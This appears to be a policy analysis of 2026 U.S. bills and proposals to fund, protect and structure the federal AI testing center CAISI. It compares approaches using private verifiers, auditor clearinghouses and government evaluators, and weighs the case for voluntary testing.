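Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 18. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would establish CAISI in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. A commerce secretary could no longer abolish the center without Congress, but could still neglect it or choose a weak director.

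People with different politics support protecting CAISI by law because each side worries about the next administration. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to protect CAISI's mission from political turnover by law, and also to bar the center from work on diversity and inclusion. Transformer argued that a statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the center, and that the added stability might attract talent.

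An authorization only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money separately, and it can leave an institution authorized but unfunded, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. A statute would still help, because Congress would have to decide to cut off CAISI's money, whereas today one official can close the center.

The bill's $20 million is also low. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and by IFP's cost model $20 million would pay for about 44 people. Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" and wanted $100 million a year. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million at the committee's session and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. Transformer's sources said instead that a procedural rule stopped such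 amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because House appropriators had set a ceiling of $20 million. Roll Call's account of the session is more direct, and the ceiling may explain why Obernolte withdrew his amendment.

H.R. 9363 would also order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into its own agency within the department. The study would consider whether the center needs more authority and money. Supporters of a move argue that Commerce's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety testing, but a move within Commerce would leave that conflict in place and separate CAISI from NIST's measurement specialists. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have moved the center out of NIST without a study, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

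By early December there was no sign that the full House had voted on H.R. 9363. *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the American Institute of Physics's record of the bill, lists the committee's approval on June 25 as the last action. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would also put a center inside NIST by law. The center would have the milder mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It could assess models using only public information or information that companies volunteer. A statute like this would make the center harder to close, but also harder to expand, because Congress would have to amend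 the law before the center could demand a model from a company.

### Steadier money

CAISI can't promise a recruit that the job will be funded in two years. H.R. 9363 wouldn't change that, because it authorizes $120 million over six years but Congress would still decide each year how much to provide. Congress could instead appropriate several years of money at once. Lawmakers tend to resist this because they lose the chance to reconsider each year, and AI testing could change a great deal over several years. A reasonable compromise would be to fund core staff several years ahead and decide on computing and contracts annually, since evaluators are the hardest to replace.

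IFP listed several ways to fund CAISI without a new law. NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to the requested $27 million would take about 2% of that flexible money, and reaching IFP's full $84 million would take about 10%. But NIST's other laboratories would have to give up the redirected money, and the next director could take it back. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, and other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI. Selling evaluations would give CAISI more than one source of income, although IFP considers this only a stopgap.

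The EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept money from companies and philanthropies and spend it on projects with NIST. IFP suggests that the foundation fund fellowships for technical talent and ambitious public-private partnerships, which are hard to run under ordinary federal rules. Congress has considered the bill in two successive sessions without passing it.

The companies with the most money to give are also the ones whose models CAISI tests. If a developer paid for a fellowship program, evaluators might go easier on it without being asked, because the center could lose next year's fellows over a harsh report. IFP's plan reduces this risk by keeping the center's core work publicly funded. Congress could go further by publishing the foundation's donors and barring developers from funding anything connected with evaluations. The foundation would then raise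 less, and some critics would still object to donations from philanthropies that campaign for or against AI regulation.

### Protection from interference

Collin Burns might have lasted longer than four days as director if the job had come with a fixed term. A term protects a director only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal, and such limits have become less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warned that recent Supreme Court decisions had put new constraints on agencies' independence. One of them, *Slaughter*, was about the president firing a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A court might rule differently on the head of a small center with no power over companies, but CAISI's staff couldn't be sure that it would.

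Congress could at least make a dismissal more awkward by requiring the secretary to explain it in writing beforehand. Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, already have that protection, but it is weak. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the required notice.

None of the main bills is known to include a fixed term. The Senate bill's section on the center sets none, and Roll Call and Transformer don't mention one in their coverage of H.R. 9363. In the version of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July, the commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this under secretary, unlike the department's others, would not need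 Senate approval.

The bills do more to protect companies' confidential information than to make test results public. Under the Senate bill, a company decides which of the material it volunteers is confidential, and only the company and the center may see the confidential material. Read literally, this would keep the material from White House officials who wanted to interfere, but also from the NSA if it had to take over a test. The head of NIST could release combined results that don't identify anyone, but wouldn't have to. PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry *AI Security and Innovation Act* describes H.R. 9363 as providing for voluntary, confidential evaluations and protecting what companies share from public disclosure and regulatory use.

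Companies need some confidentiality, but Congress could require CAISI to publicly list each completed evaluation once the model is on sale. CAISI could still withhold a result if it publicly gave a reason each time.

Reports to Congress are the most common protection in the proposals, and they differ in who writes them and what they cover:

- The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to report every quarter on international AI competition, with a classified annex, to senior officials and the leaders of several congressional committees. This would make it harder to bury findings on Chinese models, but the plan doesn't require results on American ones.
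- The Senate bill requires a yearly report on the contributions of a consortium that advises the center, and a separate progress report.
- Under the July version of FRONTIER, Congress would receive every emergency order against a model and a summary twice a year. The Government Accountability Office would also report each year on whether private verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

The Government Accountability Office's report would be the hardest for the White House to influence, because the executive branch would not write it. But it would cover the verifiers, not CAISI.

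FRONTIER's July version would also make it harder for federal officials to ignore their own evaluators. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The commerce secretary would have to put the finding in writing and, if the developer asked for a hearing, would bear the burden of justifying it. The developer could then go to court. To defend the order, officials would need test results that stood up to hostile questions.

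### Testing at the national laboratories

The Senate bill would spread some of the work across government by having the heads of NIST and the Energy Department set up a joint program of testbeds within a year. Testbeds are facilities for running tests that others can repeat. The program could use the national laboratories' computers and staff, and would prioritize finding security weaknesses, including dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Some of the testbeds could be classified.

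Where practical, the program would also produce high-, medium- and low-compute versions of each test. An evaluator with little money could use the low-compute version, provided someone had first compared it with the high-compute one.

The laboratories would be a backup for CAISI only if they could test models without its staff. If they supplied only computers, testing would still stop when CAISI did. To work without CAISI, the laboratories would have to hire people who know how to test models, and CAISI is itself short of such people. Both departments also answer to the president, so the arrangement would help testing continue after a wave of resignations, but not if the White House ordered it to stop.

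### Private verifiers and who pays them

FRONTIER would have private organizations do most of the checking. The July version would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A company could pass that audit with a poor framework, so the largest developers would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk enough. The second requirement would apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary.

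The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because it draws on the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists and leaves Commerce to license them and act in emergencies. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress shouldn't just fund CAISI to run the tests because the tests don't exist yet. That is a good reason to have several groups inventing tests, but CAISI could be one of them. Private teams would also keep working if a commerce secretary closed CAISI. The main drawback for the government may be losing staff, because verifiers could pay CAISI's evaluators more than it can.

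The developers would choose and retain the verifiers who judge them. Anthropic's draft bill has the same weakness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator would still know that a bad report might lose it the next contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so an evaluator that offended one could lose about a fifth of its possible customers.

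The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse so that participating AI developers would not choose their own auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal cites the auditing of public companies as a precedent but goes further, because those companies still pick their own accounting firms. An auditor assigned this way could write a harsh report without worrying that the developer would hire a more lenient one the next year.

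The clearinghouse's biggest weakness is that joining is optional, so a developer that expected bad results could stay out. Federal agencies could press such developers to join by buying AI only from members. The clearinghouse would also be a new single point of failure, since a government that controlled it could accredit only friendly auditors or assign none. That damage would still be easier to repair than the loss of CAISI, because the auditors would keep their own staff and tests.

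### The auditors due by December 31

Six companies are due to have outside auditors before any of these bills can pass. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire the auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) attributes the deadline to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that carries out the accord.

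Oddly, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Internal controls are also only part of the problem, because an auditor can check who has access to a model's parameters, or whether managers follow the company's release procedure, without ever running the model.

The companies are hiring the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as with FRONTIER's verifiers, but these auditors have no license that can be revoked and no law to enforce. The conflict could get worse. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The companies would then influence both the standards and the choice of people who check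 compliance. Still, auditors who start work in January could find faults while Congress is debating, and the engineers they train could later work under a stricter system.

All of these arrangements still require competent people in government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to provide independent checks first, because no private market for them exists yet. It would gradually hand the work to approved private firms, but the government would always keep the authority to act. Even OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing.

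Somebody also has to check the verifiers. An official with no experience of testing can confirm that a verifier submitted a report on time, but probably won't notice that the verifier set the token limit too low. The licensing office could repeat a random sample of assessments. If it repeated one in five, and a repeat always exposed bad work, a verifier that submitted three faulty assessments would have about a 49% chance of getting caught. Repeating a sample takes much less work than testing every model, but it requires the same skills. A licensing office without those skills would have to trust the verifiers, as NIST once trusted the NSA on random numbers.

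### Who would test under the three newest bills

Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, because Maloy is a Republican.

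| Proposal | Who tests | Government's power | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private verifiers | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Main rules within 180 days of passage (July version) |
| MONITOR | Private verifiers | Must approve an advanced model before release | No public figure |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block a release | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

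SAFE AI would add the most to the government's own capacity. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, including models the company never releases. It would also need the most people: six evaluators at each of five companies would total 30, about as many people as CAISI may have in all, which would leave nobody to write new tests or assess Chinese models. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also start to see its problems the way its staff do, so the government would need to rotate them.

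Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of software tasks that models can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. But if the center had only a few months to place evaluators in every company, it would have to hire whoever was available. Congress could shorten the wait by funding the hiring before the duties begin.

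The July version of FRONTIER has the opposite fault of setting a short deadline with few resources to meet it. The LessWrong essay notes that the bill gave its new under secretary six months to write the rules for verifiers and developers, but no authorized funding and no special hiring power. The Great American AI Act, from which FRONTIER grew, would have given these duties to CAISI, along with $100 million a year for three years and the power to pay experts above the usual scale. FRONTIER's July text doesn't mention CAISI. The essay also reports that Paul Christiano, CAISI's best-known researcher, had just left. A second Commerce office would compete with CAISI for the people who remained.

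MONITOR depends most on fast testing, because a company would have to wait for approval. If the verifiers or the officials reading their reports fell behind, the government would have to delay a harmless model or approve one that nobody had examined properly. The Institute for Security and Technology described the reverse problem in a framework that requires CAISI to test each model but lets the developer release it if CAISI misses a deadline. Such a rule restrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to meet its deadlines.

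### The case for a small, voluntary center

Many people in Washington don't want government testing to become this powerful. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, and the Senate bill states that it gives the center no new enforcement power.

There are good reasons for this position. Engineers at a company can speak more freely about an unfinished model's faults to testers who can't fine the company or delay the launch. A small office can drop an outdated test quickly, while a test written into regulation may stay in force for years after models have learned to pass it. Mandatory testing also costs a new company proportionally more than an established one. And once a test result can keep a product worth billions off the market, companies and politicians have much more reason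 to try to control the testers.

The events of 2026 weaken that last argument, because officials removed CAISI's director and halted its reports even though it had no power over companies. Developers also faced restrictions while testing was voluntary, including the June export controls on Anthropic's models. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the center-left think tank Third Way that calls for mandatory testing, argues that such unpredictable decisions slow innovation and undermine public trust in advanced models. A company might prefer a strict rule it knows in advance to a voluntary system in which officials can still take its product off the market.

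The case for voluntary testing is stronger than the case for a small center. UK AISI's testing is also voluntary, and companies find its advice useful partly because of its size. Anthropic and OpenAI released three new models on one day in September. A center of 25 people could hardly have tested all three well, even if it had received them weeks earlier.
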